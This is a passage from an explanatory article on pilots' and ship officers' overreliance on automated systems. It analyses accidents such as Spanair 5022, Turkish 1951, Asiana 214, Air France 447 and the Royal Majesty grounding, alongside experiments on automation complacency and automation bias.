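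There was one more chance to learn before the Madrid accident when, in June 2007, an MD-83, a closely related model, took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. The crew managed to keep it flying. The takeoff warning did not sound because a maintenance check in Madrid the night before had left a circuit breaker open. CIAIAC reported that the crew had trouble finding the breaker afterwards because the white band that marks an open one had turned grey with use.

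In October 2008 the European Aviation Safety Agency made the test compulsory before every flight on these aircraft. The FAA only recommended it at first.

### Did the crews rely on the warning?

The NTSB found "no indication" that the Detroit crew had failed to set the flaps because they were counting on the warning. CIAIAC attributed the omissions at Madrid to interruptions, hurry and expectation bias. Neither official account shows a pilot deciding that a check was unnecessary because a horn would catch any mistake. However, *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), from COPAC, Spain's professional college of airline pilots, argues that CIAIAC's work did not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation and that parts of it invited misreading.

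The question came up at Detroit because other Northwest crews had described briefly pushing a throttle forward while taxiing to see whether the warning sounded. If it did not, they assumed the wings were set correctly. They had a sensible reason to test it then, since the warning also covered the trim of the tail, where a tiny error could set it off on the runway and force them to abandon the takeoff. One of the airline's check pilots recommended the practice.

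A failed takeoff warning always passes this test because it stays silent. To find out whether the warning works, a crew must advance the throttles with something deliberately set wrong and hear the alarm.

The takeoff warning's silence probably misled the crew of Flight 255 once they had opened the throttles. The NTSB reasoned that it would have strengthened their belief that the flaps were extended. They therefore had little reason to think of the flaps when the stall warning began. They had heard several reports of dangerous winds near the airport and could see storms, and the captain flew as if escaping a gust. Being misled by the silence counts as an omission error, but it does not show that having the warning system made them skip the taxi checklist earlier.

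Only a comparison of error rates with and without the warning could show that. CIAIAC found 52 reports in a NASA database from pilots who had set off the warning and come to no harm. These reports show that crews forget and that the warning often saves them. But the reports are voluntary and nobody counted the flights, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Airlines learn little from ordinary flights either, because a skipped check seldom has consequences. Spain's regulator had inspected Spanair's crews 75 times in the year before the accident and noted no weakness in how they worked together, although crews naturally take more care with an inspector in the cockpit.

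The certification of the warning is better evidence of misplaced reliance. Regulators allowed it to be unreliable because they were counting on crews to set the flaps. CIAIAC concluded that pilots alone were not an adequate barrier, and that the warning had in practice become one of the last defences against a bad takeoff. Wiener and Curry were concerned about this shift from backup to main defence, but here the makers had never built the backup to be the main defence.

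### Autothrottles: New York and Amsterdam

Overreliance is easier to see with an autothrottle, because both pilots have airspeed indicators that provide independent evidence throughout the flight. On 28 February 1984 Scandinavian Airlines Flight 901, a DC-10, approached New York's Kennedy airport much too fast after its autothrottle failed to slow it to landing speed. The crew continued the approach, touched down more than halfway along a wet runway and ran off the end into shallow water. The injuries were minor. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of accidents, lists complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems as the factors cited. The autothrottle had malfunctioned on recent flights, so this crew had a particular reason to watch the speed themselves.

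Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 is a harder case. The Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Four crew members and five passengers died, and 120 people were injured (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The Board also commissioned the safety researcher Sidney Dekker to study the pilots' actions separately. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) gives the more detailed account of what the pilots could have known.

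The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The left one was faulty and had set off several warnings during the descent (Dutch Safety Board, 2009, preliminary findings). The pilots discussed the problem. They were flying with the right-hand autopilot and its computer, which used the right-hand altimeter, and they could reasonably conclude from their manuals that the fault would therefore not affect the automatic controls.

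But the autothrottle on this aircraft always took its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was on, and this was not in the manuals or the training. The autothrottle also did not compare the two altimeters. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the false reading carried no error flag, and the first officer's display showed the correct height.

Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close to the runway and above the normal descent path. The crew therefore had to descend and slow down at the same time, which required the engines at idle. As the aircraft left 2,000 feet, the left altimeter showed a height of about 8 feet below ground. The autothrottle responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down and closed the throttles in a mode called "retard flare". In this mode it no longer held the selected speed or protected the aircraft from flying too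 slowly.

The display showed "RETARD", which also appears in an ordinary descent mode where the autothrottle later goes back to holding speed. A pilot who knew the system precisely would have expected "MCP SPD" at this point, but the first officer was on the seventeenth training flight on the 737.

For the next 70 seconds nothing looked wrong, because the aircraft was descending and slowing as the crew wanted. It then slowed past the speed they had selected for landing, and the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path. Over the next 30 seconds the speed fell further while the crew worked through the landing checklist. They noticed the loss of speed when the control column began to shake, and they tried to recover, but the aircraft was already too low and slow.

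The throttles were where they should have been for the first 70 seconds, so even careful monitoring would have revealed nothing. The problem became visible in the last 30 seconds, when the airspeed was too low and the throttles had not moved forward. A pilot who read the airspeed every ten seconds would have had about three chances to notice. A third pilot was also on board to watch over the training flight.

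### Whether the Amsterdam crew should have looked harder

The Dutch Safety Board called the accident a "convergence of circumstances", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary. These included the altimeter fault and the close approach air traffic control had given the aircraft. The Board also faulted the crew for departing from standard procedures, chiefly by neglecting or dismissing signs that they should break off the approach.

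Dekker was more sympathetic to the crew. They had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing and that the autothrottle had not changed mode. People are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when a machine has just done what they expected and they know of no reason it would stop doing so. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed or that the pilots had stopped working together. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry's standard. Dekker argued that if this was not enough, few other airlines could feel safe.

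After the accident, the manufacturer in effect advised crews to mistrust the automation, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker objected that this advice conflicted with decades of research on monitoring. The advice also left in place a design in which one faulty altimeter could lead to the loss of speed control.

Dekker is right about the design, and more vigilance would be a weak substitute for making the autothrottle compare its two sources of height data. But the crew could have survived the fault without understanding it if they had noticed that the airspeed was too low and added power. Nobody did so for 30 seconds, partly because of the checklist and probably also because the autothrottle normally controls the speed. The accident therefore combined mode confusion, caused largely by the display and the manuals, with a lapse in monitoring.

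SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, a page from an online aviation safety reference, offers a more general explanation: pilots who always fly with the autothrottle on can quickly lose the habit of scanning the speed, and may then not react even to large errors. The page cites Amsterdam as an example but gives no measurements. The example is also imperfect, because the page describes what happens after an autothrottle disconnects, while the one at Amsterdam stayed engaged, which made its failure harder to notice.

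### San Francisco

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the sea wall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The aircraft, a Boeing 777, had no relevant fault. While trying to lose height, the pilot flying had unintentionally stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed, and the engines stayed at idle.

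The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which Gawron reproduces, lists the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included fatigue and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB also found that reliance on automation was one likely reason for the poor monitoring, along with expectation, workload and fatigue.

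The weather was clear, and the crew had permission for a visual approach, which pilots can fly by looking at the runway and adjusting the controls by hand. According to SKYbrary, they instead used a level of automation they were not familiar with. As at Amsterdam, the pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling their speed, and the airspeed indicators showed that it was not. But at San Francisco the crew's own action had stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed, so a better altimeter or a cross-check between sensors would not have helped.

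### Air France 447: a failure the crew knew about

Air France Flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the crew knew at once that they had to fly the Airbus A330 themselves.

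One of the two co-pilots raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The altimeters worked throughout and showed a very rapid descent. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

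This crew had plenty of evidence and every reason to look at it, but they could not work out what it meant. Their instruments made this harder. When the measured speed fell very low, the system rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again.

The two accidents therefore call for different remedies. At Amsterdam, another check of the airspeed might have saved the aircraft. The pilots of Flight 447 needed practice in recognising and recovering from a stall at high altitude, which closer monitoring or a clearer announcement of the original failure would not have given them. Automation may still have contributed through a loss of skill rather than overreliance, since pilots who leave cruising flight to the autopilot rarely fly by hand at that height.

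### Current evidence on hand flying

SKYbrary uses the term "automation dependency" to describe pilots who feel fully confident only when all automatic systems are working. They are slow to switch systems off when something looks odd, and when one fails, they try to keep the rest running instead of flying by hand. SKYbrary warns that both habits can overload the crew, leaving the second pilot less able to monitor the first.

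The most recent warning concerns small private aircraft more than airliners. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US government-industry group, published a safety briefing on 16 November 2026 about accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that about 40 such accidents happen in a typical year, that roughly half are fatal, and that the committee named autopilot use and declining hand-flying skill as possible contributors.

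An autopilot can hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on the wings or one fuel tank empties faster than the other, the autopilot keeps adjusting the controls to hold height and heading, so the pilot does not feel the change. Some autopilots in small aircraft have no link to terrain data, so they will hold a course towards a hillside.

The figures in Walsh's article do not include the share of accidents in which automation played a part, and they point at least as strongly to other causes. In 11 of the 41 accidents in one study, pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. The committee credits better cockpit technology with reducing this kind of accident overall, so it advises pilots to keep using automation but to learn its limits, know how to disconnect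 it quickly and practise flying by hand.

Pilots' own reports are a poor way to measure the problem. Gawron quotes an FAA team that reviewed incident reports in 1996. Incorrect settings appeared in 28% of the reports, but only 6% mentioned pilots being unaware of the automation's mode. The team suspected that the second figure was too low, because it is hard for pilots to report something they were unaware of.

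SKYbrary suggests that airlines use flight recorder data, which some collect from nearly every flight, to track how much their pilots rely on full automation, and that they allow pilots to fly by hand often enough to stay competent. The data show when the autopilot and autothrottle were on, but not whether anyone was looking at the airspeed.

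## The first experiments, 1983–1999

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people struggle to catch the failures of a machine that seldom fails. The paper is mainly about continuous-process industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave operators whatever they cannot automate. That usually includes the hardest job, which is to notice that the automatic system has gone wrong, find out why and take over.

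Operators who rarely control a process by hand can lose the skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Diagnosis suffers too, because people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

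An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system also knows too little about what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The operator taking over from automation has had no such preparation and must act before there is time to check and think.

Close monitoring would help with this, but Bainbridge thought it was unrealistic to expect it of operators. In experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to detect such events, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Operators will not keep checking an alarm that has worked well for a long time. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because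 people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The takeoff warnings at Detroit and Madrid later failed without any obvious sign. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automatic systems might need the most training, since they would get the least experience of trouble in ordinary work.

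*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's research and does not test how well people supervise an aid. Mackworth found his limit by studying people who had nothing to do but watch, whereas a pilot has to watch the automation while doing several other things.

### Monitoring an aid while doing other work

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington tested this situation in the early 1990s. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gave the first results, from 24 adults who flew a simple simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When it detected one, it lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed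 on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The program caught 14 of them in every block for six participants and nine in every block for another six. For the remaining 12 participants, it alternated between catching 14 and catching nine from one block to the next. The researchers told all the participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

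The two groups did about equally well in the first block, then diverged. After the fourth block, people with the varying program caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant program caught only about a third. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained the gap with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of something when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. By this reasoning, people would keep revising their view of a program whose reliability kept changing.

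Wiener and Curry had expected unreliable equipment to keep people wary, but within the constant group, participants whose program missed seven malfunctions in every block did not monitor it significantly better than those whose program missed two. But with only six people at each reliability level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The difference between the groups was large enough that a person with a less reliable program could catch more malfunctions overall than a person with a more reliable one. The varying program caught 72% of malfunctions on average, and with a person catching 80% of the rest, the pair would catch about 94%. The constant program that caught 87.5%, with a person catching a third of the rest, would reach about 92%. This does not mean designers should make aids fail more often, since Bainbridge had warned that operators would not trust a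 computer whose failure rate someone had deliberately raised.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added a second experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, bringing the total to 40 participants. This time people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the program's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do. The result does not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since each session lasted only 30 minutes.

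Some of the apparent complacency may have been obedience, because according to the 1992 account, the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel while the program handled the gauges. But obedience cannot explain why one group caught so many more failures, since both groups had the same instructions and did equally well at the other two tasks. A heavy workload also doesn't always make people rely more on a machine. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that operators let a computer do most of the work when they were not busy, and overrode it much more often when they were.

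The group also developed and validated a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a literature review from the US research organisation MITRE. Only the gauge experiments measured what people missed.

### Pilots and a false fire message

The program in Parasuraman's experiments acted by itself when it worked. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, instead studied aids that tell people what is happening and what to do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe people using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb. A pilot who sees a fire message could check it against the engine's other instruments or simply assume it is right. The assumption takes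 less time and effort and is nearly always correct, so it misleads the pilot only on the rare occasion when the message is false.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, a fire warning appeared on the display but the other indicators did not support it, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

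Many of the pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator never showed, an effect the researchers called phantom memory. If a crew can sincerely remember seeing signs that were never there, accident investigators need recordings as well as interviews to establish what the crew looked at.

The pilots knew the rule they broke, but the aid may not have been to blame. No group in this experiment faced the same situation without it, and a fire warning puts any pilot under pressure to act quickly. A separate study by other researchers offers some comparison. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews shut down an engine when they had equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

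Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, examined whether accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's actions to others, could reduce overreliance on automation. Students and commercial pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. When the researchers tried to create accountability in the pilots' simulator study, performance did not change significantly.

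### Students with and without an aid

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA published an experiment that included people working without an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the method and results in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always right.

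Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). One of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
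| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about six. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have begun to do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. That estimate treats all errors as equally serious. It also depends on the scoring. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, even if the student pressed the wrong button, and students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

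Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly at the aid's own level of reliability, 88%. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that they simply obeyed the aid. A student who did only what the aid announced would have got all 88 events right where the aid was correct and none of the 12 where it failed. The actual students caught nearly half of the aid's failures and made mistakes on some events where it was right.

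The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they thought, on average, that it had announced about 81%.

Some attitudes did correlate with errors. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was fairly strong, at 0.66. Skitka's report also says that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall results somewhat contradictory. But the figures in its table show the opposite, with fewer errors among students who estimated that the aid failed more often. These students may have watched closely because they distrusted the aid, or noticed more of its failures because they were watching.

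Skitka gave Aviation Today several reasons for this behaviour: people take shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. If people share responsibility with a machine as they do with a colleague, adding a second person might not make them more careful.

A further experiment tested 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, for omission errors (missing events the aid did not report) and commission errors (following its wrong instructions). Working in pairs did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or training students that they must verify every instruction. Students whose training explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as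 many events, since there was no instruction from the aid to remind them of the training.

### How far the results carry over to real work

Most of the participants were not professionals, and nothing serious depended on their performance. The students in the 1999 experiment spent little more than an hour on the recorded flights and took part for course credit. A pilot who has used a warning system for years has had far longer to learn when to trust it, but also to lose the habit of checking it. The pilots' response to the fire message suggests that expertise offers little protection. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. However, the students who learned about commission errors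 made about a third fewer of them.

The experimental aids also failed far more often than real ones. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong on 12% of events, and Parasuraman's program missed between 12.5% and 44% of malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still be a problem with an aid that was at least 99% reliable, but they had not tested one. People might well check such an aid even less, and with good reason, because most of their checks would find nothing. Measuring this would require very long sessions, or many participants who each met a single failure.

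Most of these experiments recorded what people did but not what they looked at. A student who followed a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have read it correctly and believed the aid instead. Skitka recognised that these were competing explanations. They call for different remedies, since making a gauge easier to see will not help someone who has read and dismissed it. Later experiments recorded which information people opened before they decided.

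### Ignoring an aid after false alarms

Operators can also neglect an aid or use it less than they should. Parasuraman and Riley call this "disuse", and they call overreliance "misuse". They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they partly blame designers who do not consider how rare the danger is.

A warning device needs a threshold for sounding an alarm. If designers lower the threshold, the device misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. When the danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger arises on 1 occasion in 1,000, and that a sensitive device catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions. In 100,000 occasions it would give 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 11 would be real.

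A less sensitive device might catch 90% of dangers and give a false alarm on 0.1% of safe occasions. Nearly half of its alarms would be real. If operators ignored half of the sensitive device's alarms but acted on all of the less sensitive one's, they would respond to about 50 of the 100 dangers with the sensitive device and 90 with the other. A designer who compared only how many dangers each device detects would choose the wrong one. But operators who fully trust the less sensitive device may stop looking for the ten dangers it misses.

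Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who work with the system. The operator is left with whatever was not automated, much as Bainbridge had described. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to both overreliance on automation and neglect of it.

Overreliance and neglect need different treatment. Telling operators that an aid can be wrong may make an overreliant crew check more, but it gives a crew tired of false alarms another reason to ignore the aid. One crew's neglect can also mislead the next crew, as may have happened at Detroit if someone pulled the takeoff warning's circuit breaker to stop a nuisance alarm.

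## Ships that trusted satellite positions, 1995–2026

The NTSB drew on the experiments by Parasuraman's and Mosier's groups when it investigated the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty on 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, at 10:25 p.m. Its officers thought it was in the shipping lane to Boston, about 17 miles farther east. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

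The weather was clear and the sea calm. All the navigation equipment worked except for one cable, which had come loose the day before.

### How the ship lost its satellite position

The ship took its position from GPS, the US satellite navigation system. The receiver stood by the chart table, behind the main console, and a cable connected it to an antenna on the bridge roof. Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, had moved the antenna in February 1995 to give it a clearer view of the satellites. The cable lay unprotected where employees sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda on 9 June, the cable began to separate from its connector. The signal came back briefly, then stopped for good at about 1:12 p.m.

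The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its compass heading and its speed. The estimate leaves out any sideways push from wind and current. The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. The officers were probably too far away to hear it.
- Its small screen showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it could not calculate a position from satellites. The letters stayed there for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what they meant but testified that they had not seen them.
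- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
- It changed a marker in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's software did not read the marker.

The last of these failures came from a mismatch between two manufacturers' equipment. The industry's data standard had no code for a GPS receiver using dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept labelling the data as GPS and relied on the "invalid" marker to signal the change. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the marker, since the company claimed its equipment was compatible with the standard.

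To detect bad GPS data, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent.

The officers had good reason to expect an alarm. When buildings or the ship's own structure partly blocked the satellite signals, the GPS position jumped, the radar map jumped with it, and the alarm usually sounded. But a complete loss of signal was almost undetectable from the console.

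The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. The autopilot could use either GPS or Loran-C, but it could not compare them.

### Half a knot for 33 hours

The ship sailed for 33 hours and 13 minutes between the final loss of the signal and the grounding. It drifted 17 miles in that time, an average of 0.51 knots (nautical miles per hour). This agrees with the half a knot given in Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*.

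Wind explains most of the ship's drift. The NTSB estimated that the east-northeast wind, averaging about 16 knots, could have created a current of 0.32 knots. Over 33 hours, this current would have carried the ship nearly 11 miles, and the wind blowing on its high sides would have pushed it further. The ship was travelling at about 14 to 19 knots, so its actual path differed from its heading by only one and a half to two degrees.

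The ship drifted at half a knot, or 200 metres in about 13 minutes. An alarm comparing GPS with Loran-C would have needed a wider limit, because the two normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda. With a two-mile limit, it would still have sounded within about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

Every hour, the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates copied from the GPS receiver. The plotted positions therefore always agreed with the radar map and did not provide an independent check on the automatic system.

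### The evidence the officers had

| Evidence | Who had it, and when | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C receiver | All the officers, throughout the voyage | The navigator compared it with GPS at 12:30 p.m. on 9 June, before the failure. The chief officer testified to two comparisons on 10 June. The second officer did not use it. |
| Depth sounder | Second officer, for perhaps the last 40 minutes | Nobody displayed the depth on the console. The alarm setting was 0 metres, for use in harbour, instead of the usual 3. |
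| Radar echo of a buoy | Chief officer, 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | Took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes |
| Absence of the next buoy | Second officer, around 9:40 p.m. | Told the master, the ship's captain, that it had appeared |
| Yellow light to port | A lookout, about 8:30 p.m. | Reported it to the second officer, who took no action |
| High red lights to port | Both lookouts, shortly afterwards | Reported them to the second officer, who took no action |
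| Fishing boats' radio calls | Anyone listening to channel 16, from 8:42 p.m. | Nobody on the ship is known to have answered |
| Blue and white water ahead | A lookout, a few minutes after 10:10 p.m. | Reported it to the second officer, who took no action, and the ship sailed through it |

The red lights the lookouts reported were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the Boston lanes cannot normally see. The lookouts also reported a flashing red light on the port bow. According to the NTSB, checking the chart would have shown that the nearest such light was on the buoy marking Rose and Crown Shoal.

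The second officer had also shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. At about 10:20 p.m. the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw the island less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### How a GPS position confirmed itself

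A line of buoys separates northbound from southbound ships in the Boston lanes. The southernmost buoy, BA, should have exposed the error. The master had asked the chief officer to call when it came into view.

At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo some 7 miles away. It appeared when and where BA was due, on top of BA's symbol on the radar map. The ship passed it 35 minutes later, a mile and a half away, but the chief officer could not see it by eye because of glare from the setting sun.

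The echo probably came from another buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. Drifting at half a knot, the ship was by then about 15 miles from its indicated position, in roughly the same direction, so AR appeared on the radar where BA should have been.

Radar measures an object's distance and direction independently of GPS, but an echo does not identify a buoy. The chief officer identified the buoy from a map that depended on GPS, then circularly took its presence as confirmation that the ship was on course. The buoys' lights could have exposed the error, since BA flashes four times every 20 seconds and AR flashes every 2.5 seconds, but the officer did not see a light. Checking the Loran-C receiver would also have exposed it.

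The chief officer was partly unlucky, because an echo at the predicted time and place is usually good evidence. With almost any other position error, there would have been no buoy there. His more serious mistake was leaving out the uncertainty when the master telephoned. He reported passing the buoy and detecting it on radar, but did not mention the glare. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., did not hear about it either.

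The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but twice told the master, when asked, that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that the radar might have missed the buoy. The master's questions were a sensible check, but both answers depended on the GPS receiver. The master never compared the GPS and Loran-C positions or asked the officers to do so.

### Doubts about the testimony

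The chief officer testified that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position at both 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on 10 June. This is hard to believe, because by 5 p.m. the ship was about 14 miles west-southwest of its GPS position, and a working Loran-C receiver would have shown that. The receiver gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence of an earlier fault.

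The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems, but it did not explain why the chief officer testified that he had compared them. He may have misread the receiver, invented the comparisons or remembered some from another day. People may make such mistakes sincerely, as the pilots did when they remembered signs of an engine fire that their simulator had never shown.

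One fishing boat's crew gave the cruise ship's position over the radio in English, and the crews of two boats agreed in Portuguese that the ship was in the wrong place. Someone interrupted to ask them to change channels. A company spokesperson later said the voice may have been the second officer's, but the NTSB could not confirm this. The NTSB considered the lack of a reply from the ship reasonable, because the English calls conveyed no urgency and gave a position far from where the second officer thought the ship was.

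The investigators could not question the second officer about the calls. The grounding happened in international waters, so the NTSB took part in a Coast Guard inquiry without the power to summon witnesses. The NTSB learned of the calls after the hearing, and by then the company had dismissed the officer, who was no longer available in the United States.

### Overreliance or bad design

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge. In the NTSB's report on Flight 401, overreliance had appeared only in the analysis. The statement also lists the company's failure to train the officers properly, deficiencies in the system's design and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB cited inadequate international standards for training and design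 as contributing factors.

The case against the design is strong. Connecting an external alarm, reading the "invalid" marker or comparing GPS with Loran-C would each probably have prevented the grounding. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, called deficiencies in the design "error-inducing" and asked the company to build systems that compare several independent position receivers. The second officer had learned to use the equipment in three weeks on the job, with no classroom course, simulator or test, and had probably seen very few malfunctions.

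The equipment's design explains most of the crew's failure to notice the problem on the first day, when the ship was in the open ocean with no landmarks or buoys. The main evidence then was the small letters on the GPS screen and the Loran-C receiver. Design explains much less of the last two hours, when the second officer could tell that a buoy was missing and that lookouts were reporting strange lights without understanding the GPS receiver. By the officer's own account, the GPS position outweighed the missing buoy, which is automation bias in the narrow sense. The officer, who was less than six weeks into the job, may also have been reluctant to admit to the master that the buoy had not appeared, but there is no evidence either way.

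An alarm for lost satellite signals would have revealed this fault, but officers who took every position from GPS would still have been unprepared for a fault that the alarm did not cover. They had reason to trust GPS, which had worked well on the ship for about three years. But comparing it with Loran-C took very little time, and a mistake near the shoals could have endangered more than 1,500 people, so they were relying on GPS too much even before the lookouts reported anything.

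In its report on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB used Wiener and Curry's idea of a backup that becomes the main defence. Letters on the screen were the primary sign that the satellite signal had been lost, but the officers had probably come to depend on the position alarm instead. The NTSB gave the 1987 Detroit crash as another example, writing that the crew had apparently relied on the takeoff warning instead of checking the flaps. Its earlier report on that crash had found no indication of this, and the Royal Majesty report offers no new evidence. The idea fits the Royal Majesty better, because its officers said they recognised bad GPS data by the alarm and the jumping map.

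### Groundings with electronic charts

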